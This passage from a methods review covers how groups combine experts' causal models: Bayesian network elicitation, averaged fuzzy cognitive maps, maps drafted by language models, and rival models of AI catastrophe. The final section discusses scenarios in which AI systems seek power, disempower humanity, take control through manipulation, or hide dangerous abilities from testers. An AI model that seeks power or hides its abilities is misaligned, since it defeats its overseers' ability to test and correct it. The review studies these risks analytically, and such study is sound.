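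| Checks | Modellers and experts try out scenarios | New experts review the graph | Everyone tries out scenarios |

None of them requires unanimity at any step, and in all three the modeller or facilitator can overrule the experts.

### Variables and arrows

Modellers usually start with the variable they want to predict, then add others that affect it or help predict it. In the tuberculosis network, that variable was whether a migrant would have the disease in future. The other seven variables included age, region of origin, current infection and a blood test result.

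Eight variables allow 56 possible arrows. The modellers sorted the variables into four tiers (background, current disease and tests, treatment, future disease) and ruled out arrows from a later tier to an earlier one, which left 34. The experts said which arrows they accepted, first alone and then after reading one another's answers and comments. Each "yes" counted +1 and each "no" −1, and the modellers kept arrows that scored at least +3. If all eight experts answer, an arrow needs at least six "yes" votes. Because the tiers limit any cycle to at most three variables, requiring more than two thirds of the votes prevents cycles, provided that everyone answers and no expert's own answers contain a cycle.

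Some experts changed their minds in the second round. Several commented that the blood test is less reliable in young and old people. One expert who had rejected an arrow from age to test result then accepted it, and another still rejected it but became less confident.

The experts also voted down the arrow from the decision to do a blood test to the test's result, which was an obvious mistake. One expert wrote that the decision "doesn't change the outcome". But "no result" was one of the result's possible values, and it applies whenever the test isn't done, so the modellers added the arrow. The experts' comments revealed that they had disagreed about what the variable meant, which the vote count alone couldn't show.

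The COVID-19 team relied on discussion. It held seven two-hour online workshops, in which 26 experts spent a total of 106 hours. The modellers brought a draft graph and went through it one variable at a time, asking what directly causes the variable and what it directly affects. When experts said that two variables influenced each other, the modellers drew only one arrow, choosing a direction that created no cycle and represented the earliest, fastest or strongest influence. Fifteen follow-up meetings, mostly with one expert each, took another 20 hours.

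The experts agreed on most of what was known, except about the immune system. The team eventually set its immune model aside, partly because so much of it was contentious and partly because diagnosis and prognosis didn't seem to need the detail. The team also had to settle two smaller controversies. The graph includes all three routes by which the virus may reach the lungs, although the experts thought one less likely than the others. Some patients with dangerously low oxygen don't feel breathless, perhaps because the virus affects the nervous system, but the team left that path out as too speculative.

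Leaving out a doubtful arrow is riskier than including it, as it was with high voting thresholds. Mascaro and colleagues list these issues beside the graphs but don't draw alternative graphs, because they judged the differences too small to need them.

### Filling in the tables

Suppose famine has three levels of severity and four causes, each with three levels. Its probability table has 3⁴ = 81 rows with two free numbers in each, or 162 numbers. If eight experts answer every question twice, they make 2,592 judgements for this one variable.

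Modellers therefore simplify the graph first. Dropping one cause leaves 27 rows. Modellers can also group the causes in pairs, so that drought and pests affect famine only through "food supply", while conflict and high prices affect it only through "access to food". If each new variable has three levels, this gives three tables of nine rows each, also 27 in total. But grouping assumes that once we know the food supply and people's access to food, learning about the drought can't change the probability of famine. The experts may never have considered whether this independence holds.

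The tuberculosis network's probability tables had 138 rows. The modellers asked the experts about 18 of them, mainly best and worst cases, and averaged the answers after two rounds. They left the tables for age and region blank, to be filled in for whichever population the network is used on, and generated most of the others by interpolation.

In its simplest form, interpolation gives each cause a weight and has it add a fixed amount to the probability, regardless of the other causes. This can badly misrepresent an expert. One of the experts in the earlier famine example gave famine a probability of 0.9 if drought and instability both occur and 0.1 otherwise. A program that is given only the 0.1 and the 0.9, and weights the two causes equally, will give famine a probability of 0.5 after either cause alone. If the causes are independent and each has a probability of 0.5, interpolation raises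 the overall probability of famine from 0.30 to 0.50.

The tuberculosis modellers had a partial safeguard because they had also asked the experts about several intermediate rows of the table for current infection. They could try different weights and keep the table that came closest to the answers. In the famine example, one extra question about drought without instability would have revealed the error.

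Experts can also misjudge the rows they do fill in. Werner, Hanea and Morales-Nápoles (2018), in *Eliciting Multivariate Uncertainty from Experts*, review the common errors. People confuse the probability of a positive test given disease with the probability of disease given a positive test. They also overestimate the probability of an effect given something they see as its cause. Two methods help with the first error: asking experts to explain how the variables are related before they give any numbers, and asking about frequencies, such as how many of 100 people with the disease would test positive. For combining the experts' answers, the review recommends basing independence on structural information, much as Bradley and colleagues do when they settle the graph first.

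Werner, Bedford and colleagues (2017), in *Expert judgement for dependence in probabilistic modelling*, found extensive advice on eliciting a single uncertain quantity but very little on eliciting the relations between several. Bayesian networks were a partial exception.

### Checking how the network behaves

Once the tables are full, the group enters evidence and checks whether the network's results make sense. One of BARD's training problems concerns Sam, a swimmer who faces a drug test. One swimmer in a hundred cheats, and the test gives a false positive for 2% of innocent athletes and misses 5% of cheats. After one positive sample, the probability that Sam cheated is 32%, and after a second it is 96%. Sam then turns out to have been taking a permitted medicine that raises the false positive rate to 10%, and the probability falls to 49%. People find this kind of reasoning hard, but a network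 does it automatically if its arrows and tables are right.

If an answer looks wrong, the group goes back to an earlier step. *Bridging the gaps in test interpretation of SARS-CoV-2 through Bayesian network modelling* describes a network for interpreting COVID-19 tests. Its developers gave it provisional probabilities and adjusted them until its behaviour matched what they and their experts expected, then took the structure to a second workshop. Comparing a network with the experts' expectations can reveal mistakes in how their beliefs were turned into a network, but not mistakes in the beliefs themselves.

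Reviewers who didn't help make a graph are a stronger check on it. Such experts took part in 10 of the 11 follow-up meetings in which the COVID-19 team reviewed a workshop's graph. But they were looking at a finished graph, and it is easier to accept someone else's graph than to draw the same one from scratch.

### Keeping rival models in a fishery

For the Central Baltic herring fishery, Haapasaari, Mäntyniemi and Kuikka, in *Involving stakeholders in building integrated fisheries models using Bayesian methods*, asked six stakeholders what affects the herring's growth, natural mortality and egg survival. They expressed each person's assumptions in probabilities and, rather than ask for one shared graph, combined the views by Bayesian model averaging, which gives each whole model a weight. Mäntyniemi, Haapasaari and colleagues (2013), in *Incorporating stakeholders' knowledge to stock assessment*,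 then used data on the herring stock to set the weights, giving more weight to views with more support in the data.

Under this method, stakeholders don't have to compromise or fill in probability tables for a graph they reject, but the average may lose an independence that they all accept. The stock data can't distinguish between causal theories that predict them equally well.

The data also can't determine what the model should cover. In *Baltic Herring Fisheries Management*, Kuikka, Mäntyniemi and Haapasaari (2012) asked five stakeholders to draw the whole management problem. The scientists included only biology, while the fisher, the manager and the representative of an environmental organisation also included markets and the fishing industry. A biologist's model may predict the stock well but be of little use to a manager who wants to know how boats will respond to a lower quota.

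### Giving each panel its own part

Some problems are too large for any one group to discuss in full. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, European countries took conflicting measures, and several institutes responded by building a shared system for nuclear emergencies called RODOS. It chains separate models of the release, the spread of the plume and people's exposure. Smith, Barons and Leonelli (2015), in *Coherent Frameworks for Statistical Inference serving Integrating Decision Support Systems*, report that these models passed one another only average values, which ignores uncertainty and can be very misleading. Suppose harm equals the square of the dose, and the dose is equally likely to be 0 or 10. The expected harm is 50, but someone who knows only the average dose of 5 will calculate 25.

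Smith and colleagues propose an "integrating decision support system", in which each panel of specialists is responsible for one part of a larger model and supplies the probabilities for that part alone. In a system they were developing with Warwickshire County Council to address food poverty, crop experts would forecast yields, supply-chain experts would estimate what the shops can stock, and doctors and nutritionists would judge the effects of malnutrition. The price of oil affects both farming and transport, so the system needs a single shared estimate of it. If two panels used different estimates, the whole system would be incoherent.

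*A decision support system for addressing food security in the UK* (2020) sets out when the parts fit together. In plain terms, the conditions are:

- **Agreed structure**: all the panels accept the same causal structure, such as a causal Bayesian network.
- **Delegability**: everyone adopts each panel's judgement about its own part, because nobody else has information that would change it.
- **Separate information**: the evidence behind one panel's judgement says nothing about the other panels' parts.
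- **Adequacy**: what the panels deliver is enough to calculate the expected value of every policy.

Each panel can then use whatever methods it likes and revise its own part without rebuilding the rest. It may not need to provide full distributions. In the radiation example, the average and variance of the dose are enough, because harm depends only on the dose and its square.

The requirement for separate information is the hardest to meet. It fails if climatologists and crop experts rely on the same doubtful rainfall records, since an error would then affect both parts. It can also fail when new data arrive. If a dataset records drought, conflict and famine together, each panel can update its own table. But if it records only famines, an unexpected run of them could mean that the climatologists underestimated drought or that the political scientists underestimated conflict. The more one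 panel underestimated, the less the other needs to revise, so they can no longer update separately.

Dividing the work also does not resolve disagreements about the graph. It prevents disputes between panels over numbers by assigning each number to one panel, but each panel must still settle disputes among its own members.

### How good are the results?

The best evidence on groups comes from a controlled experiment with BARD. Korb, Nyberg and colleagues (2020), in *Individuals vs. BARD*, randomly assigned 198 people to 25 teams that used the software. Another 58 people worked alone with Google's office programs and some training in calculating probabilities by hand. Over five weeks they wrote reports on three problems, two of them in two parts, and markers scored the reports without being told who had written them:

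| Average score | Individuals | BARD teams | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking and cancer | 3.5 | 7.4 | 13 |
| Kernel error, part 1 | 4.1 | 8.4 | 18 |
| Kernel error, part 2 | 2.8 | 9.8 | 16 |
| Cyberattack, part 1 | 2.2 | 5.0 | 22 |
| Cyberattack, part 2 | 3.0 | 5.4 | 16 |

These differences are very large, between 1.4 and 2.2 standard deviations of the individuals' scores. About half of the participants in each condition dropped out, but Korb and colleagues give good reasons to doubt that dropout explains the result.

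The reason for the teams' advantage is less clear, because they had both the software and one another. In an earlier experiment, people who used BARD alone earned 48% of the available points, compared with 32% for people without it, so building a network seems to help by itself. Korb and colleagues take the wider gap in the team experiment, 41% against 17%, as a sign that teamwork adds a further benefit. But the gap is wider only because the people without BARD did much worse this time. The teams scored lower than the earlier solo users, who came from a different pool and could earn bonuses for good work.

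The experiment also provides little evidence about experts who disagree. The problems had correct answers and included all the necessary probabilities, so nobody had to estimate anything. The markers scored the reports, not the networks.

In *Improving the production and evaluation of structural models using a Delphi process*, Bolger, Nyberg and colleagues scored graphs drawn by participants. Each participant drew a graph, saw and rated six by other people, and could then revise their own. The revised graphs were closer to the correct answer than the first attempts, and the top-rated graphs were closer still. Adopting the best-rated graph, as BARD allows, is therefore a reasonable way to settle a dispute, at least when the problem has a known answer and somebody has come close to it.

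Real projects rarely have a known answer to check against, but the tuberculosis team could compare its graph with one that modellers had built separately by interviewing experts, after reducing it to the same eight variables. The two graphs differed by eight arrows, although they averaged only about 12 each. Some of the differences came from a variable for refugees that only the interview-based model included. This variable affected both current and future disease, and when the modellers removed it, they had to add arrows to account for those effects.

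A health department needs to know whether the two networks would lead it to test different people, which a count of arrows doesn't show. A group can check this by removing or reversing each disputed arrow, asking the experts again for any probabilities this affects, and seeing whether the recommended action changes. No survey seems to have counted how many projects do this, but it is clearly not routine, unlike trying out scenarios.

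Such a test can be applied to Sam's case, where the network assumes that the two samples go wrong independently, given the drug and the medicine. If they shared every error, the second positive would add no information, and the probability of cheating, before anyone knew about the medicine, would be 32% instead of 96%. The rules of the problem require 98% for a ban, so Sam would not be banned either way. With a threshold of 90%, Sam would be banned only if the errors were assumed to be independent.

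## Combining fuzzy cognitive maps from stakeholders

Filling in probability tables is hard even for specialists with a facilitator. Anglers or farmers may know a lot about what affects what without being able to give a single conditional probability. Researchers who want to use such knowledge often ask for a fuzzy cognitive map instead, which is a diagram of concepts joined by arrows with weights between −1 and +1. A positive weight means more of the first concept leads to more of the second, and a negative weight means it leads to less.

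The engineer Bart Kosko introduced fuzzy cognitive maps in the 1980s as an extension of Robert Axelrod's cognitive maps. *Participatory Development and Analysis of a Fuzzy Cognitive Map*, a study of the bio-based economy in England's Humber region, stresses that the numbers have only relative meaning. A weight of 0.8 means a stronger influence than a weight of 0.4, but it isn't a probability or a measured amount.

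### Running a map

Each concept has a value between 0 (off) and 1 (fully on). To find a concept's next value, one multiplies the current value of every concept by the weight of its arrow into that concept, and adds up the results. A function Φ then squashes the total back into the permitted range:

next value of j = Φ(Σ value of i × weight from i to j)

In the simplest version, Φ switches a concept on if the total is above zero and off otherwise. Osoba and Kosko (2019), in *Beyond DAGs*, use a map of dolphins and sharks with these weights, where each row lists the arrows leaving a concept:

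| From | To clustering | To fatigue | To rest | To threat | To flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering | 0 | +1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Fatigue | 0 | 0 | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Rest | 0 | −1 | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| Threat | +1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Flight | −1 | +1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

Suppose a shark appears, so that only "threat" is on. Its row switches on clustering and flight. Adding the rows for clustering and flight gives −1, 2, 0, −2, 0, so only fatigue comes on next. Fatigue leads to rest, and resting dolphins attract a shark, so the map predicts a repeating four-step loop.

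One can also hold a concept on, which resembles an intervention. For example, if the shark's pursuit is held on, the map settles into a three-step loop in which the dolphins cluster, flee and tire but never rest. Other maps settle into a single unchanging state, and some with graded values never settle.

### Averaging the weights

The usual way to combine maps is to average their weight matrices. One lists every concept that anybody used, adds a row and column of zeros to each person's matrix for each concept they left out, and takes a weighted average of each cell. *Ecological Models Based on People's Knowledge* (Özesmi and Özesmi, 2004) sets out a step-by-step mapping method for building ecological models from the knowledge of experts and local people.

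Osoba and Kosko point out that if the experts are a random sample, the average of their maps approaches the average for the whole population of experts as the sample grows. But this guarantees only that the average will represent expert opinion, so any mistake the population shares will remain.

The combined map depends heavily on how the method treats a missing arrow. Osoba and Kosko count it as zero, because they assume that an expert who leaves out a concept is implying that it is causally irrelevant. Aminpour, Gray and colleagues (2020), in *Wisdom of Stakeholder Crowds in Complex Social-ecological Systems*, average only over the people who drew the arrow. If two people out of ten give an arrow a weight of 0.6 and the rest leave it out, the first method gives 0.12 and the second gives 0.6.

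The three experts in the earlier example agreed that drought causes migration but disagreed about whether it does so through crop failure, conflict or falling wages. Suppose each gives both arrows on their own route a weight of 0.8. Ignoring Φ, the effect along a path is the product of its weights, and the effects of separate paths add up, so each expert thinks drought affects migration with a strength of 0.64. If missing arrows count as zero, the averaged map gives 0.21, a third of what each expert believes. If they count as no answer, it gives 1.92, three times what each expert believes. Both averaged maps still show that drought increases migration, unlike the map produced by majority voting on arrows.

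Zero suits an arrow that someone rejected, and "no answer" suits one they never considered. As with causal graphs, a blank could mean either. Under the second method, nobody can vote against an arrow, because a rejection counts the same as no answer.

Matching concepts also takes judgement. Suppose one person draws an arrow from drought to hunger with weight +0.8, and another draws one from drought to food security with weight −0.8. The two people agree, but the average of their maps depends on how the analyst matches the concepts. If the analyst treats hunger and food security as opposites, the combined map has a weight of +0.8 on hunger. If the analyst keeps them separate and counts missing arrows as zero, it has +0.4 on hunger and −0.4 on food security. If the analyst merges them without reversing the sign, the weights cancel and the map shows no effect.

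### Arrows that cancel

The same thing can happen when people actually disagree. Suppose one person thinks food aid reduces conflict, with weight −0.8, because hungry people fight. Another thinks it increases conflict, with weight +0.8, because armed groups steal it. The average is zero, however one treats missing arrows. The combined map then shows no effect, which both people deny, and looks the same as if nobody had drawn an arrow.

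In the bent coin example, the averaged probability of 0.5 still reflected uncertainty about which expert was right, but an averaged weight of zero does not. If an aid agency thinks either person could be right, it faces a serious risk of making the conflict worse, and that risk does not appear in the averaged map.

Osoba and Kosko describe a remedy from Kosko's original work, which gives each concept an opposite, or "dis-concept", so that every weight can be positive. Food aid then has an arrow of 0.4 to conflict and another of 0.4 to peace, so the map keeps both opinions. However, this doubles the number of concepts, and the map's predictions may be hard to read if conflict and peace are both active. A simpler precaution is to report both the average and the spread of each arrow's weights.

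The ambiguity of averages matters even more when people give only signs. Osoba and Kosko recommend asking for −1, 0 or +1, because experts agree more readily on the direction of an effect than on its strength. But an average of 0.4 can then mean that 40% of people drew a positive arrow and the rest drew none, or that 70% drew a positive arrow and 30% a negative one.

### Why the averaged map behaves differently

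An indirect effect depends on the product of several weights, and the product of averages is generally not the average of the products. For a path of two arrows, the difference is the covariance, across experts, of their weights for the two arrows. This is the same formula that made drought and instability dependent in the linear pool. It can go wrong in either direction:

| | Aid → government strength | Government strength → peace | Aid's effect on peace |
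|---|---|---|---|
| **Case 1** | | | |
| Person 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Person 2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Averaged map | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| **Case 2** | | | |
| Person 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| Person 2 | −0.8 | −0.8 | 0.64 |
| Averaged map | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first case, the averaged map contains an effect that neither person believes in. That may be an improvement if each had overlooked the other's arrow, but not if they had rejected it. In the second case, aid has no effect in the averaged map, even though both people think it promotes peace, one because it strengthens an effective government and the other because it weakens an oppressive one.

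Cycles can make the difference larger. In the earlier example, three experts' votes produced a cycle from yields to famine to conflict and back to yields, although each expert had left out one of the arrows. Replacing "yields" with "poor harvest" makes all the weights positive. If each expert's map starts with a poor harvest, Expert 1 predicts famine and then conflict, Expert 2 predicts no further trouble, and Expert 3 predicts only famine. In the averaged map, each arrow has a weight of 0.67. With the on-off rule, a poor harvest leads to famine, conflict and another poor harvest, repeating forever, even though no expert predicted a second poor harvest.

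Part of this comes from the on-off rule, under which any positive total switches a concept fully on. Without it, the effect would shrink to 30% of its previous size each round. The modeller normally chooses Φ, so participants may know little about how their arrows will behave.

In *Combining Relevant Expert Knowledge Using Mixtures of Feedback Fuzzy Cognitive Maps*, Adigun, Panda and Kosko (2026) created seven artificial experts by randomly altering a 13-concept map of stroke risk. Excluding trivial outcomes, each expert's map had one to three long-run patterns, each a fixed state or a loop of two to five steps. The equal-weight average of the seven maps had two fixed states and two loops.

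One proposal is to change the weights to suit each question. It first makes a Bayes-like adjustment to each map for what the others contribute, then gives an expert more weight the further their predictions lie from those of the mixture. One expert who started with half the total weight ended up with 8% to 13% of it, depending on the question. The method is meant to favour experts who add information, but it can also favour experts who are simply wrong, because they disagree with the mixture too. An agency that mainly wants predictions could instead run each person's map separately and compare the results, which keeps any prediction that all the maps share.

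### What changes compared with Bayesian networks

Unlike a Bayesian network, a fuzzy cognitive map can contain cycles, so averaging such maps always produces another usable map. *A generic shallow lake ecosystem model based on collective expert knowledge* (2006) combines the maps of eight lake scientists into one with 32 variables and 113 arrows, and reports the combined map's cycles as a finding about how lakes behave. A cycle can appear only because the maps were combined, so it is worth checking whether any of the experts believes in it.

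Combining the maps can destroy a shared judgement about influence, though not a probabilistic independence, since the maps contain no probabilities. Averaging mostly preserves shared judgements about single arrows. If nobody draws an arrow, the average has none, and if everybody gives it the same sign, the average keeps that sign. But averaging can destroy shared judgements about indirect effects, as the example of aid and peace shows.

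Giving up probabilities makes it harder to reason from effects back to causes. A Bayesian network can calculate the chance that there was a drought, given a famine. Osoba and Kosko concede that a fuzzy cognitive map can't easily do this, and that a user may have to try many starting states to see which ones lead to the observed result.

### Two studies of fisheries

Aminpour and colleagues tested pooled maps about northern pike in north-western Germany, where angling clubs manage their own waters. The details here come from Aminpour Mohammadabadi's (2020) dissertation, *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of Stakeholders to Understand Social-Ecological Systems*, which reprints the study. In total, 135 anglers, 52 club managers and 31 fisheries managers each drew a map using a standard set of concepts, such as spawning grounds and angling pressure, and could add others. The benchmark was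 the average of maps drawn by 17 fisheries scientists.

The researchers averaged the maps within each of the three groups, then pooled the groups by taking the median of their three weights for each arrow. Of the strong arrows in either the pooled map or the benchmark, about 70% were in both, compared with 53% to 63% for the separate groups' maps and about 30% for random maps. In 10,000 random scenarios, the pooled map's predictions were also closer to the benchmark's, on average, than any single group's.

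The method of pooling made a large difference. The scores below combine errors in structure and in predictions, and a perfect match would score 1:

| How the 218 maps were pooled | Score |
|---|---|
| One average of everybody | 0.36 |
| Average of the three group averages | 0.56 |
| Weighted average of the group averages | 0.59 |
| Geometric mean of the group averages | 0.62 |
| Median of the group averages | 0.65 |

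With a single average, adding people beyond a certain point made the match worse. Aminpour and colleagues attribute this to social influence, because anglers who learn from one another share biases. But they assumed this influence rather than measuring it, and the way they treated missing arrows suggests another explanation. An arrow that only one person draws enters the average at full strength, so a larger sample adds more of these arrows to the map. The benchmark came from only 17 people and would have fewer of them. Pooling in two steps reduces the problem because the second step counts an arrow missing from a group's map as zero. It also stops the anglers, who made up 62% of the sample, from dominating the result.

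The second study, Aminpour, Gray and colleagues (2021), in *The Diversity Bonus in Pooling Local Knowledge About Complex Problems*, concerned striped bass in Massachusetts. Participants drew their maps online, with five required concepts and any others they liked, and the researchers then gave similar concepts a common name. Eight fisheries experts rated the pooled maps without knowing whose they were. Aminpour Mohammadabadi reports these average ratings in an earlier version of the study:

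| Map | Participants | Accuracy of structure | Accuracy of predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recreational fishers | 13 | 48% | 39% |
| Commercial fishers | 11 | 43% | 39% |
| Fisheries managers | 8 | 55% | 50% |
| All three groups | 32 | 65% | 75% |

The experts also found fewer missing or unnecessary concepts in the combined map. They judged 20% of its composition to be wrong in one of these ways, compared with 32% to 55% for the separate groups' maps.

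Both studies present this as a benefit of diversity, but the diverse group was also the largest, and only its map went through the median step, which removes any arrow that just one group drew. So the comparison can't separate the effect of diversity from those of size and pooling method. The published bass study adds simulated groups and compares their maps with an ecosystem-based fishery management model. Diverse groups did better there too, which is useful because that benchmark doesn't depend on experts' impressions of the maps.

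The pike benchmark can show that stakeholders' pooled views resemble scientists' pooled views. This is valuable where there are no scientists to ask, but it doesn't show that either group is right about pike. German anglers take a 30-hour course that includes aquatic ecology, so some of the agreement may come from what they were taught. The benchmark also averages the scientists' views, so if they disagreed about the sign of an effect, their answers could cancel out, and a stakeholder map would score well for leaving the arrow out. A map can also match the scientists' closely without representing what the anglers think.

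### Maps drafted by language models

*The Agentic Leash* (2026) describes language-model agents that extract fuzzy cognitive maps from documents or transcribed speech. A long text can be split into chunks, each chunk mapped separately, and the maps combined as a mixture. The result depends heavily on how missing arrows are treated. If one chunk out of twenty states an effect with weight 0.8 and the others don't mention it, counting the missing arrows as zero reduces the weight to 0.04, although nothing in the text contradicts the effect.

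In *Causal Autoencoder-like Generation of Feedback Fuzzy Cognitive Maps with an LLM Agent* (2025), a language model describes a map in ordinary prose and then rebuilds the map from that description. Comparing the two maps shows how much information the translation loses, but not whether the original map was correct.

Kafantaris (2026), in *LLM for the development of FCM*, used the language model Qwen2.5-32B to build a map from TripAdvisor hotel reviews, and compared the satisfaction the map predicted with the reviewers' star ratings, which the model had not been asked to infer. This checks the map against ratings rather than another map. However, the same person wrote the review and chose the rating, so agreement would show that the model had understood the reviews, not that it had found what causes satisfaction. The map for Greek reviews was also star-shaped. If every factor points straight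 to satisfaction, the map has no indirect effects or cycles, and so none of the problems they cause when maps are averaged.

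## Combining models of AI catastrophe

People who worry about advanced AI disagree with people who don't, both about probabilities and about which variables matter and how they combine. This makes rival models of an AI catastrophe a hard test for every method described so far.

### Rival models and their variables

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith divides the risk into six stages, each conditional on the ones before it:

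1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that make plans, understand their situation and have powerful abilities.
2. There are strong incentives to build them.
3. It is much harder to build such systems so that they don't seek power against people's wishes than to build ones that do but still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, and cause more than $1 trillion of damage.
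5. Their power grows until they have permanently disempowered nearly all of humanity.
6. This amounts to an existential catastrophe, which means that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

Carlsmith's figures for the six stages multiply to about 5%, and he later raised his overall estimate to about 10%.

*Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* contrasts this chain with the AI researcher Nate Soares's view. Carlsmith's model is conjunctive, because catastrophe requires all six conditions, while Soares's is disjunctive, because any one of several conditions is enough. For example, researchers might fail to work out how to make AI safe, or they might succeed but have their work ignored by a careless competitor.

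Many sceptics use neither structure. They start from the fact that past forecasts of doom and of technological revolutions have often been wrong. They also point out that people who warn of a disaster tend to underestimate how hard others will work to prevent it.

The MTAIR (Modelling Transformative AI Risk) project first mapped the main arguments and then built a working model. The model contains Carlsmith's six stages and several broader considerations, including the sceptical ones. Users choose how much weight to give each.

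| | Main variables | How they produce the outcome | Shared with Carlsmith's chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | The six stages | All must happen | – |
| Soares | Ways in which safety could fail | Any one is enough | The outcome and, roughly, the difficulty of making AI safe |
| Sceptic | Record of past predictions, society's ability to respond | Sets a low starting probability | The outcome |
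| MTAIR's working model | The six stages and broader considerations | Weighted average of their answers | All six stages |

Even variables that look the same may be defined differently. One forecaster may define advanced AI by its effect on economic growth, another by its performance on a range of tests, and a third, like Carlsmith, by abilities that would help it take power. Researchers disagree about which of these will come first, so a probability estimated under one definition can't simply be used in a model that relies on another.

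A stage can also fail to fit an expert's scenario. If AI takes control quietly, through manipulation and economic pressure, there may never be $1 trillion of damage before the takeover. Another problem is that Carlsmith's third stage can be true even if some developers build safe systems, which might help to defend against the unsafe ones. Researchers at an MTAIR workshop suggested splitting this stage into one question about whether anyone builds unsafe systems and another about how hard it is to build safe ones.

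The compatibility tests for merging causal models are of little use here. MTAIR's weighted average does not need them, because it only requires the models to estimate the probability of the same outcome. If Carlsmith's chain gives 5%, the sceptical considerations give 1% and the chain has three times their weight, the result is 4%. But this figure does not show what would happen if someone changed one of the stages in the chain.

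### Six stages, two experts

Suppose that two experts do accept the same six stages. One gives each stage a probability of 0.9, and the other gives each 0.3. There are two obvious ways to average their views:

| | Each stage | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 0.9 | 53% |
| Expert 2 | 0.3 | 0.07% |
| Average of their final answers | – | 27% |
| Product of the averaged stages | 0.6 | 4.7% |

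As with pooling answers and pooling tables, the 27% is appropriate if one of the experts is right about every stage, and the 4.7% is appropriate if being right about one stage is unrelated to being right about another. The truth is probably somewhere in between, since an expert who is too pessimistic about making AI safe may well be too pessimistic about containing it, but could still be right about the incentives to build it.

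The two methods also respond differently to events. Suppose the first three stages happen. Expert 1 thought this much more likely than Expert 2 did, so someone who averages their final answers should now give Expert 1 a 96% chance of being right and the remaining three stages a 70% chance of happening. Someone who averages stage by stage learns nothing about the experts and gives the remaining stages a 22% chance.

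The 4.7% depends on how finely the group divides the story, even though the experts' beliefs stay the same. If the group joins the stages in pairs, the experts give each pair probabilities of 0.81 and 0.09, which average 0.45. Multiplying across the three pairs gives 9.1%. If the group treats the whole story as a single stage, the answer is 27%.

Neither number settles the experts' dispute. The two might disagree about the third stage because one thinks current training methods reward deception and the other thinks researchers will soon fix this. Averaging their estimates gives 0.6, but good evidence about training methods would move the group towards 0.9 or 0.3. A funder deciding whether to pay for research on training methods needs to know why the experts disagree.

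It also matters whether a model treats catastrophe as the end of a chain of stages or as something that can happen by several separate routes, especially if people avoid extreme probabilities. Someone who answers 0.5 to every question about Carlsmith's six stages gets a 1.6% chance of catastrophe. If the questions were instead about six things that must *all* go right to avoid catastrophe, the same answers would give 98.4%. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* notes that both structures are simplifications, and that a disaster could happen if A and B are both true or if C is.

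### Uncertainty about the numbers and the structure

Forty-two people from online communities interested in AI risk answered questions in 2022 based on Carlsmith's stages. The questions concerned a catastrophe from AI that escapes human control, assuming someone builds advanced AI. A computer then generated 5,000 artificial forecasts. For each forecast, it picked a respondent's answer at random separately for each stage and multiplied the answers together.

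About half of these forecasts were below 3%, although their average was 9.65%. The analysis summarised them with the geometric mean of the odds, about 1.6%, and concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is low.

The two experts' estimates above show how this skew arises. If we pick an expert at random for each stage, the possible products have a mean of 4.7% but a median of only 2.0%. A single low probability makes the product much lower, and a high probability at another stage can't make up for it because no probability exceeds 1.

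Critics raised good objections to the conclusion, arguing that the ordinary average of the forecasts is the one to act on. If a coin toss decided whether the risk was 1% or 49%, a sensible person would bet as though it was 25%, but the geometric mean of the odds would give 9%. The geometric mean can be a reasonable way to merge several people's forecasts of one event, but most of the 5,000 forecasts were not made by any actual person. The ordinary average also requires no sampling, because it must be close to the product of the average answers, which was 9.7%.

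The skew in the distribution is not evidence of safety. In MTAIR's model, adding uncertainty to Carlsmith's figures lowered the median risk from 5% to about 0.75%, while the mean hardly changed. If the model instead makes survival depend on a series of successes, the same uncertainty raises the median risk. The low median also depended on a few very low answers. Dropping the lowest tenth of answers raised the geometric figure from 1.6% to about 7%.

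The artificial forecasts also don't describe possible worlds. Two people might both put the risk at 50%, one because she thinks unforeseeable events will decide the outcome, and the other because he thinks making AI safe is either easy or nearly impossible. Their survey answers are identical, but only he believes that we may already live in a safe world.

All of this assumed Carlsmith's structure. A later model used the same survey but replaced the chain with a race between catastrophe and researchers learning to make AI safe. This lowered the estimated risk from AI that escapes human control from 9.8% to 6.7%. Some of the drop doesn't represent a safer future, because the model also allowed other disasters to happen first. The model also assumed that researchers solve the safety problem in one step and that this removes the risk entirely. The reduction might be smaller if progress were partial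 or easy to reverse. Still, changing one structural assumption can move the estimate by about a third, even when the experts' probabilities stay the same.

Most people who write about AI risk argue in prose, so there are few other structures to compare. A search of the main online forums, also in 2022, found only one model with explicit probabilities, Carlsmith's, and ten reviews of it that gave their own figures. Some of his reviewers left stages blank because they were reluctant to accept how he divided up the problem.

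Researchers have therefore tried using language models to turn prose arguments into Bayesian networks. In one prototype, the program first extracts the claims and the arrows between them, which a person can check before the program adds probabilities. Suppose an author writes that current methods might make AI safe, but that commercial pressure makes technical solutions insufficient by themselves. The program may record a claim about methods and another about pressure but miss the connection between them, which was the author's point. Such failures can be useful when they expose an ambiguous sentence. The developer has proposed testing the program on contradictory, circular and misleading texts but has not reported results. A missing arrow in an extracted network is even harder to interpret than one in an expert's own graph, because the omission could come from the author, the text or the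 program.

### Questions that divide worried and sceptical forecasters

An alternative to merging the models is to look for the questions on which they disagree. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) exchanged arguments about the risk of extinction. The two groups still disagreed about the risk from AI afterwards, even though they agreed on many numerical predictions about AI progress. They therefore seem to disagree mostly about what follows from that progress, and about how much to trust a long argument about something without precedent.

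A question about the near future is worth asking if the answer should bring the two sides closer together. Suppose a worried forecaster puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% and a sceptic puts it at 1%. The question is whether, by 2030, testers will catch an AI system hiding dangerous abilities from its developers:

| | Chance of "yes" | Risk if "yes" | Risk if "no" | Risk now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
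| Worried forecaster | 50% | 35% | 5% | 20% |
| Sceptic | 10% | 5.5% | 0.5% | 1% |
| Gap | | 29.5 points | 4.5 points | 19 points |

A "no" would nearly close the gap, but a "yes" would widen it, even though it would make the sceptic more than five times as worried as before. The sceptic expects the gap to shrink to 7 points on average and the worried forecaster expects 17, because they disagree about which answer is likely. They need another question, about what happens after testers catch such a system, to find out why a "yes" would leave them so far apart. For example, the sceptic may expect governments to step in.

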